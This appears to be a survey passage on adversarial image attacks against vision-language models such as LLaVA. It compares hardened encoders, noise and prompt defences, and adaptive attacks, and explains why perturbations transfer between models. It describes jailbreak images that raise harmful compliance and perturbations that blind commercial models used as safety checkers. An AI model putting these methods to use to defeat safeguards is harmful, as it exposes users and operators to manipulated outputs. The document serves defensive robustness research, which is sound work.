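A simple example shows why some loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs is hard to avoid. Suppose thousands of pixel values are each 0.01 brighter, on average, in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Together, these values separate the two animals well. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can shift each value by about three times that difference, making a cat's values look like a dog's. A robust network therefore has to ignore these differences, even though they would help it classify unaltered photographs.

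### Replacing CLIP and nothing else

TeCoA, a method from Mao and colleagues, applies adversarial training to CLIP. It uses one text for each ImageNet category, such as "a photo of a dog", and trains the image encoder to match the embedding of an attacked image to that of the correct text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits TeCoA with starting a line of text-guided methods and proposes a version that uses better text.

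Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe two drawbacks of using TeCoA for a vision-language model in *Robust CLIP*. Training on ImageNet's categories can distort the embeddings of everything outside them. TeCoA's loss also depends only on the angle between embeddings, so it treats the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) as identical. The rest of an LVLM was trained on vectors of particular lengths and may work poorly when those lengths change.

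Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), uses no labels and no text. If φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, the loss for an image x is

L(φ, x) = maxδ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The inner maximization is an encoder-only attack much like VEAttack, and training then moves the perturbed image's embedding towards the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. If the original embedding is (2, 1) and the worst perturbation moves the new encoder's output to (2.5, 1.5), the loss is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The budget also includes leaving the image unchanged, so the clean image's new embedding can be at most √0.5 ≈ 0.71 from the old one. A low loss therefore keeps the new encoder compatible with a language model trained on the old encoder's embeddings.

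Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They then put the encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo without changing the connector or the language model. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA on COCO captions and VQA v2 questions. The attack was untargeted, had full access to the model, and repeatedly ran Auto-PGD on the images for which earlier runs had failed.

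| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

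FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mostly in clean performance. Under attack the two are fairly close, and TeCoA is marginally ahead on questions.

The hardened encoder, FARE, was more effective against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 images for each sentence. They ran Auto-PGD for 10,000 steps because the attack was much weaker with 500. With the original CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded every time at perturbation budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at either budget. With FARE trained at 2/255, it succeeded in three of 150 attempts at 4/255.

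They conclude too strongly that attacks of this kind are no longer possible once their encoder replaces CLIP. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and the result holds only for the budgets they tested. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) repeated the test at 8/255 in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, and targeted attacks on a FARE-based LLaVA largely succeeded again.

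### Larger encoders, and training the rest of the model

Malik and colleagues dropped the requirement that a hardened encoder stay close to CLIP. They used AdvXL encoders, which had been adversarially trained on web-scale image–text pairs, and trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them in the usual way. In some versions, they also adversarially trained the connector and language model, using three PGD steps at 4/255 per example and keeping the vision encoder frozen.

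The next table gives average scores over two captioning sets and four sets of questions. The attacked scores come from repeated Auto-PGD runs at 8/255. AdvXLCLIP-L is the AdvXL encoder that matches CLIP's size.

| Encoder | Adversarial training of the rest | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
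| CLIP | yes | 54.8 | under 1 | 36.6 | under 1 |
| FARE | no | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | no | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

In the second row, adversarial training of the language model on top of an ordinary CLIP encoder ruined performance on clean inputs and did not improve it under attack. The language model evidently could not learn to recover the scene from vectors that an attacker had moved so far. On top of a hardened encoder, the same training improved captioning a little and question answering somewhat more. Letting the encoder change during this stage reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

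Using a larger encoder improved captioning as much as adversarially training the rest of the model. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H, paired with a language model trained in the ordinary way, averages 100.0 on clean captions and 44.2 under attack across the same two sets. Its clean score is nearly the same as CLIP's, so with enough data and a large enough network, the expected loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training can nearly disappear, at least on this measure.

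Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower robustness to its being trained to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings. They may be right, but FARE was also trained only briefly, on ImageNet, while the AdvXL encoders learned from far more data, and their comparison can't separate the two effects. They also argue that training on images paired with text matters more than scale alone. Their best evidence is that AdvXLCLIP-L did better than two larger AdvXL encoders that had a further round of adversarial training on ImageNet labels. They also cite the weak result of a small encoder trained only on ImageNet, but that could be due to its size.

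Hardened encoders have some drawbacks that average clean scores don't show. Accuracy at reading text in photographs was 42.9% with CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L. Hardened encoders also performed badly in fog and low contrast. Going from the lightest to the heaviest artificial fog reduced LLaVA's caption score by 14% with CLIP, 84% with FARE and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. An unhardened encoder might therefore be a reasonable choice for a car or an outdoor robot, even though it is easier to attack.

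### How much of the weakness is in the encoder

Replacing only the encoder gives a rough measure of how much of the vulnerability comes from it. At 4/255, the attack lowered LLaVA's caption score by 112.4 points with the original CLIP encoder. Switching to FARE raised the attacked score by 37.8 points, about a third of that loss. At 2/255, it recovered nearly half. The remaining loss doesn't necessarily come from the language model, because perturbations still move FARE's embeddings, though less far than CLIP's. The same calculation for AdvXLCLIP-L at 4/255 gives about 82%, but with a weaker attack and a language model trained for the new encoder.

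Transfer tests are better evidence, because they vary the encoder and the language model separately. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share a CLIP encoder but have different language models and connect them to the encoder in different ways. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images on OpenFlamingo at a perturbation size of 4/255 and gave them to LLaVA, whose caption score fell to 25.5. Adversarial images computed on LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3.

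Malik and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the same language model and changing the encoder. Images computed at 4/255 on LLaVA with AdvXL-H, one of the larger AdvXL encoders, barely affected LLaVA with CLIP, which scored 123.1 compared with 126.5 on clean photographs. The CLIP version is very easy to fool, so the attack must have failed because the perturbations didn't transfer to its encoder. Whether untargeted attacks transfer between LLaVA-like models therefore depends heavily on whether the models share an encoder, and very little on whether they share a language model.

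They also gave LLaVA two encoders at once. The robust AdvXL-G kept a caption score of 93.2 under attack at 4/255 when used alone, but only 18.1 when combined with CLIP, which scored 12.4 by itself. Attacking the weaker encoder was enough because the language model did not learn to rely on the robust one when the other was corrupted. Adding a second encoder to improve vision may therefore undo the protection of the first.

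The language model still matters for robustness. Adversarial training of the connector and language model improved answers to questions. An attacker with full access still removed more than half of the best model's caption score with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

### Jailbreak images

Jailbreaks are a tougher test for hardened vision encoders, because refusal depends on the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA and counted how many of 40 harmful requests the model then answered.

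| Budget | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the adversarial image made LLaVA answer twelve more requests with CLIP and two more with FARE. The hardened encoder blocked most of the image's effect, even at four times the budget used in its training. It did not prevent LLaVA from answering the dozen requests it already answered without the adversarial image, which safety training would need to address. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since they used one existing attack and did not design a stronger one for their encoder.

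Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with about 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. At 16/255, it gave 573 toxic outputs with CLIP, 274 with FARE, 217 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 196 when they also trained the rest of the model adversarially. At 128/255, FARE gave 626, more than CLIP's 541, while the two AdvXL versions gave 271 and 261. Malik and colleagues report no counts for unaltered images, so the attack may not have caused some of these outputs. The test also measures toxicity, not compliance with harmful requests.

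### Noise, compression and warnings

Few operators will retrain a model from the encoder up. An easier defence is to process each incoming image so that the perturbation stops working. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include much of the perturbation. Purification uses a diffusion model to add noise to the image and then remove it, in the hope of recovering a natural picture without the attacker's changes. The simplest of these defences only adds random noise.

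Malik and colleagues found that adding noise to the input of LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders, and hardly changed clean scores. The noise appears to work by partly reversing the attack's effect on the encoder's vectors. Strong noise raised the cosine similarity between the vectors of an attacked image and those of its clean original from 0.53 to 0.71. An optimizer tunes its perturbation to exact pixel values, so random changes disturb the perturbation more than they disturb the scene. With their best hardened model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could do little to improve it.

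Heavy image processing can worsen a model's captions. Between the mildest and harshest settings of a standard corruption test, Gaussian noise cut the CLIP-based model's caption score by 34% and JPEG compression by 11%.

A defence can also work through the prompt. Earlier researchers had found that warning the model about a possibly altered image, or putting a random string before the question, made it more robust. Malik and colleagues tested these prompts against a stronger attack and found only marginal gains for the ordinary model. This would be expected if the language model receives vectors of the wrong scene, since a warning carries no information about the right one. The prompts helped more when the encoder was robust.

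An operator also can't safely rely on another vision-language model to check images, since that model's vision encoder can be attacked too. Nie and colleagues asked commercial models whether images contained unsafe content. Without an attack, GPT-5.5 flagged an average of 76.3% of the unsafe images and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 65.7%. With O-Attack's perturbations, these rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%.

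### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look strong only because the attack ignored it. Let T be the processing applied to the image before the model receives it. An attacker who doesn't know about T maximizes L(x + δ), but the attack succeeds or fails on L(T(x + δ)). An attacker who does know can optimize the right thing:

maximize the average of L(T(x + δ)) over the random choices in T.

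This is expectation over transformation, which also keeps a printed patch working from different angles. If T contains a step without a useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step weren't there. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this with the codebook of an image tokenizer.

Researchers learned this lesson from work on classifiers. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine new defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

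Malik and colleagues accounted for this in their main noise test by averaging the attacker's loss over several noisy copies, and the noise still helped. But their detailed results for each noise level assume an attacker who is unaware of the noise, and they acknowledge that noise doesn't protect against an attacker who adapts fully. They present it as a practical measure against attackers who don't know exactly what the operator does, which seems accurate. No comparable result supports relying on compression or purification against an informed attacker.

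Hardened encoders have passed a stricter test, in which the attacker had the gradients of the whole defended model. Even so, their measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. At 8/255, LLaVA with FARE kept a COCO caption score of 48.6 after a single Auto-PGD run but 17.9 after the repeated runs, so the single run alone would have made the defence look nearly three times as good.

### Longer reasoning

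Some commercial models can vary how much computation they use for reasoning before they answer, which could be a convenient defence. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a variety of attacks better when they reasoned for longer. In many cases, with some important exceptions, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero.

Nie and colleagues, however, found in 2026 that more reasoning did not consistently lower the success rate of O-Attack images on either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. They tested both models at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% at high effort, and the average similarity between the model's description and the target's rose from 0.601 to 0.649.

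They suggest that reasoning can amplify the error, but the evidence is weak. The rates seem to come from only about 100 image pairs, and with so few, a difference of six points is no larger than its standard error. It is safer to conclude only that high effort didn't help much, because even a small test would have shown a drop in attack success to near zero.

The two results don't really conflict. Most of OpenAI's tests used text, where the model can compare the attacker's additions with the user's real request or the developer's rules. Extra reasoning gives it more chances to detect the mismatch. O-Attack changes the image itself, and the model has no clean copy to compare it with. The models and the definitions of success also differ, so neither result's figures can be applied to the other's attack.

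Reasoning might still help with images that keep traces of the original scene, such as the one with the sheep and motorboat, which Seed 2.0 Lite recognized as a surreal edit. But it can also help an attack succeed. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the attack failed when GPT-5.5 answered directly, but at high reasoning effort the model described the attacker's target scene.

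## What the cases share with attacks on small networks, and where they differ

Almost every attack on a large vision-language model (LVLM) adapts a technique that researchers first used on image classifiers. The table pairs each technique with its newer form and shows what changed.

| Technique on classifiers | Form on LVLMs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the loss of a label | PGD or Auto-PGD on the loss of an answer | Loss: a sum over tokens |
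| Carlini–Wagner attack, with Adam and bounded variables | VMA | Loss: the probability of a chosen token sequence |
| Attacks on hidden layers | VEAttack | Loss: the angle between patch vectors, with no label or question |
| Momentum, random resizing, several surrogates | M-Attack, O-Attack | Surrogate: CLIP encoders, with a photograph as the target |
| Gradient estimates from queries | AttackVLM's second stage, ZO-SPSA | Loss: text similarity or the probability of a fixed answer |
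| Universal perturbations | CroPA, jailbreak images for many requests | Prompt handling: an average over prompts |
| Printed patches computed over many views | Patches against robots | Measure of success: a failed task |
| Adversarial training | FARE | Loss: distance from the original encoder's embedding |

Attacks on LVLMs use nearly the same optimizers as attacks on smaller networks. In their survey of ten years of attacks, Zhang and colleagues list PGD, Auto-PGD, the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack among the methods used against LVLMs, along with DeepFool, an older method that looks for the smallest change that alters a classifier's label. Attackers of classifiers wanted perturbations that still work when the model, image or physical surroundings are changed. Attackers of LVLMs also wanted an image to work for many prompts, and an image optimized on a collection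 of harmful text to work for requests outside that collection.

The same method can still work on two systems for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues treat the cause of adversarial examples as an open question even for classifiers. Experiments on LVLMs can at least roughly test four possible reasons for the resemblance.

### Gradients through the whole system

PGD needed only a new loss because an LVLM, like a classifier, is differentiable from its pixels to its output. The gradient gives the attacker a direction, but it doesn't guarantee that a tiny step in that direction will change the answer. LLaVA with the hardened FARE encoder is as differentiable as LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, yet it resisted targeted attacks at small budgets that always succeeded on the CLIP version. Differentiability makes the search efficient, but it doesn't explain why a small perturbation is enough. Part of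 the explanation is the linear argument that many tiny aligned changes add up, which applies to any network with enough inputs.

### Inherited encoders

Most LVLMs started with an existing vision encoder. Of the 21 open LVLMs in Zhang and colleagues' table of attacked models, 17 use an encoder from CLIP or from EVA-CLIP, a closely related family. The table dates from 2024, and some developers have since trained their encoders much further. Still, a shared encoder explains why images that spoil one open model's captions often spoil another's. Replacing only the encoder restored a third to a half of the caption score that LLaVA lost under attack.

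It is less clear that CLIP inherited its weakness from classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared encoders trained in four ways: on labels, by matching two altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They put a simple classifier on top of each encoder and tested whether adversarial examples for one also fooled the others. The examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

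Li and colleagues did not test CLIP, whose training is also contrastive but matches images with captions. If their result extends to large models, CLIP should be a good surrogate only for encoders trained somewhat like CLIP. There is some evidence for this, since M-Attack-V2 did better on the GPT-6 models after its designers added a small vision-language model and a surrogate trained without captions.

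Other evidence suggests that attacks don't need such varied surrogates. Nie and colleagues also tested MPCAttack, which combines three CLIP encoders with the same two extra surrogates. It averaged 64.6% on their ten commercial models, while O-Attack reached 77.1% with the three CLIP encoders alone. But the methods differ in other ways too, and the commercial models' encoders may have been trained similarly to CLIP. Zhang and colleagues' table leaves the encoders of closed models blank.

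Inheritance therefore explains much of the transfer of attacks among open LVLMs, but not why an encoder trained on 400 million captioned images is so easy to fool.

### Predictive features that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers are easy to fool because they learn real patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image.

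Suppose a feature f(x) averages +0.3 for cats (y = +1) and −0.3 for dogs (y = −1), and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 in either direction with an invisible perturbation. The average of y·f(x) is 0.3 on ordinary photographs and −0.2 under attack, so the attacked feature tends to indicate the wrong animal. Ordinary training uses only the unaltered photographs, so it does not favor ears or tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

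To test this, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new label for each image in a training set. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it the new label, then stored it under that label. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Classifiers trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 96.6%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

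The perturbations may also have added a little visible evidence for the new label, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh that found a small effect of this kind. A second version of the experiment largely addresses this concern. It gave every image of one class the same wrong label, so all the dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. A classifier that learned the visible shapes would then get real dogs wrong, but the fresh classifiers still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

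This could also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, and they don't rule out other causes. They mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach a new classifier anything useful.

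Li and colleagues dispute the claim that the faint patterns a label-trained classifier relies on are as informative as visible ones. They trained encoders on CIFAR-10 images that contained only the faint patterns, then compared each encoder's accuracy with that of one trained the same way on natural images. With the worst of the four training methods, the encoder reached 31% of the natural-image encoder's accuracy, compared with 79% for images built from robust features. They conclude that the faint patterns are shortcuts that suit one way of training. This weakens the claim, but the patterns could still explain why attacks transfer between similarly trained networks.

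For LVLMs, the idea that features are shared seems more important than the idea that people don't notice them. Nie and colleagues amplified the perturbations for three pairs of photographs. AnyAttack's looked fragmented or irregular, while those from O-Attack, which transferred best, contained recognizable outlines of objects in the target photograph. Three pairs are weak evidence, but O-Attack may work largely through features that people also use, made too faint for them to notice.

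### More freedom than the answer needs

Another explanation depends only on the number of adjustable values in an image and the number of possible labels. The image has so many values, and there are so few labels, that for every label some small change to the image may produce it. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested this idea on language models because their output length can vary as well as their input size.

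Fort's attacker changed the vectors that represent the first a tokens of a random text, just after the model had looked them up. The goal was to make the model continue with an exact sequence of t random tokens. Each attack used up to 300 steps of Adam. For every a, Fort measured t_max, the length at which half of the attempts succeeded, and found a nearly straight line:

t_max = κ · a.

For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, κ was about 128. An attacker who controlled the vector of a single input token could therefore dictate about 128 output tokens. Fort then converted both sides to bits:

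χ = d·p / (κ · log₂V),

where d is the number of entries in a vector, p the bits per entry and V the vocabulary size. One vector in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 entries of 16 bits, or 32,768 bits. The 128 tokens need about 15.6 bits each, or 2,005 bits in total, which gives χ ≈ 16. Across five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, χ stayed between 15 and 25. The highest value for any model was 49, for Phi-1.

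Attacks on token vectors appear much stronger than ordinary text attacks, mostly because the attacker can adjust more. On the smallest Pythia model, a text attacker had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token, while a vector attacker had to change only 1/24 of one token's vector. By that measure, the vector attack is almost 200 times as strong. But choosing a token gives the attacker only about 16 bits, and a vector in this model has 8,192. The text attack used about 8 input bits per output bit, and the vector attack used about 22. Fort notes that LVLMs insert images as vectors among those of the words, which gives an attacker more to adjust than text does.

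A similar count for images shows how much room there is. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. At 8/255, each can take 17 levels, from eight below its original value to eight above, if none is near the end of the scale:

150,528 × log₂17 ≈ 615,000 bits.

An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs

100 × log₂32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The attacker controls about 410 input bits for each bit of the answer. Even at Phi-1's rate of 49 input bits per output bit, producing the answer would use only about 73,000 input bits. Choosing one of a classifier's 1,000 labels takes only about 10 bits of output, so an attacker there has far more input bits to spare. This difference fits the finding that longer target sentences are harder to produce.

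The count is suggestive, but it can't prove that an attack exists. A model that answered "yes" to every image would take the same 615,000 bits of input, but no attacker could change its answer. FARE stopped targeted attacks when the changes to the image were small, even though it left the number of possible images the same. Fort's attacker also changed the vectors directly, with no stated limit on the size of the change, while an image attacker can only reach vectors that the encoder produces from images close to the original.

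In the attack on OpenFlamingo, the number of different images a budget allowed predicted success poorly. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 1/255 allows three levels for each colour value, or about 239,000 bits in total, and 4/255 allows nine levels, or about 477,000 bits. Specifying a short sentence takes perhaps 150 bits, far fewer than either budget provides, but the sentence about vaccination seldom appeared at the smaller budget and usually appeared at the larger one. Success depends more on how far the encoder's vectors can move than on how many different images there are.

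Extra freedom may even reduce transfer, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest for jailbreak images. They compare the ease of attacking eight models at once with Fort's earlier result, in which a single perturbation made a classifier assign many images to many chosen labels.

### Where the resemblance ends

The success of an untargeted attack on a classifier is easy to define, and Wang and colleagues measure it as the share of altered images that the classifier mislabels. An LVLM's answer is open-ended, so someone has to judge whether it is wrong, or close enough to the target. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four ways to do this. Human review is the most reliable but too expensive for large tests. String matching takes little compute but ignores meaning. Trained toxicity classifiers may miss kinds of harm that were absent from their training data. A language model can also judge the answers,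 but its accuracy depends on the quality of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers often combine several methods.

An agreed measure does not guarantee fair comparisons either. When Wang and colleagues ran many classifier attacks under the same conditions, some newer attacks did worse than older ones. For example, AI-FGTM had an average success rate of 36.3% over 13 models, while the momentum attack from 2018 averaged 38.3%. Studies of LVLMs have this problem as well as the disagreement over judges.

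A vision-language model can be given different prompts about the same image, so a perturbation may fail at its original goal and still cause wrong answers to other questions. On six commercial models, M-Attack produced a description close enough to the target in 39.7% of attempts. In a separate test with questions about the source photographs, its images cut the same models' average accuracy from 60.7% to 29.3%. The success rate for descriptions alone would understate the harm to someone who relies on those answers.

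An ordinary classifier does not refuse requests or take actions. An attack on it is complete once it makes a mistake, whereas an agent's mistake does harm only if the agent then acts on it.

### Why altered scenes transfer and jailbreaks seldom do

O-Attack changed the descriptions that many commercial models gave, while Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed on almost every new model. Both attacks change pixels, so the difference must come from what each attack has to make the model do.

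The similarity between encoders helps to explain the first result. Nie and colleagues measured it with centered kernel alignment (CKA) and found it between late layers of CLIP and of the open model InternVL3.5. If both encoders place a picture of sheep near other pictures of sheep, an image altered to move towards those pictures in one encoder has a good chance of moving towards them in the other.

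CKA ignores rotation. Suppose encoder A gives a picture of a motorboat the vector (1, 0) and a picture of a sheep (0, 1). Encoder B is identical except for a quarter turn, so it gives the motorboat (0, 1) and the sheep (−1, 0). CKA rates the two encoders as perfectly similar, although their vectors for the same picture are at right angles.

An attacker perturbs the boat photograph until A's vector for it becomes (0, 1). If B responds to the altered pixels in the same way, its vector becomes (−1, 0). B's language model has learned to describe that vector as sheep, so the attack transfers. If the attacker instead adds A's change in the vector, (−1, 1), to B's boat vector, the result is (−1, 2). Its cosine similarity is 0.89 to B's boat and 0.45 to B's sheep, so B would probably still describe a boat.

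Gupta and colleagues found the same gap between the two kinds of similarity in language models. Some independently developed models had a CKA as high as 0.99 even though their vectors had almost no cosine similarity, and jailbreak vectors seldom transferred between such models. A high CKA is therefore a good sign for an attacker who wants to imitate a picture, but it is weak evidence that an unusual vector will have the same effect on two models.

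A jailbreak image seems to need a vector that ordinary pictures don't produce, since no ordinary picture switches off refusals. Developers train every LVLM to connect pictures of sheep with words about sheep, but nothing in training makes two models respond the same way to an image that overrides one model's refusals.

Two experiments with shared encoders support this account. Untargeted adversarial images computed on OpenFlamingo also ruined LLaVA's captions, although the two models share only their encoder. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, sharing an encoder did not help jailbreak images transfer between models. An error in the encoder is often enough to produce a wrong description, but a jailbreak also depends on how the rest of the model processes the encoder's output.

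Perturbations that make an image imitate another picture seem to transfer well between models, while those that force particular words or commands usually don't. This holds whether or not the output is harmful, so refusal itself is probably not what makes the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that Bailey and colleagues optimized images on two LVLMs for goals other than jailbreaks and also failed to show transfer. VMA's perturbations, which force exact sentences, transferred poorly between architectures, and WebMirage's images, which force a particular click, seldom worked on other model families. Readable text in an image can still work across models because many of them have learned to read.

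Encoder similarity can't yet explain why M-Attack succeeded about twice as often on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on GPT-6 Astra. Nie and colleagues measured similarity only on ordinary photographs and had no access to the encoders of closed commercial models.

The newer jailbreak images that did transfer, such as those in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, are harder to explain. Most of them had to work for only one request, which may have let the optimizer use features that many models share. The models may also have become more alike. Gupta and colleagues cite the hypothesis that internal representations converge as models grow. If so, attacks that depend on particular vectors should transfer more often in future. Because the attack methods changed along with the models, the higher success rates aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

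Part of the original contrast also comes from unequal tests. In O-Attack, an image had to produce one roughly similar description, while in the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, one image had to draw useful harmful answers to many different requests. A fairer experiment would compute both kinds of image on the same surrogates, with the same budget and one goal per image, and test them on the same victim models. The gap would probably shrink, but the failures of VMA and WebMirage on unfamiliar models suggest it would not disappear.
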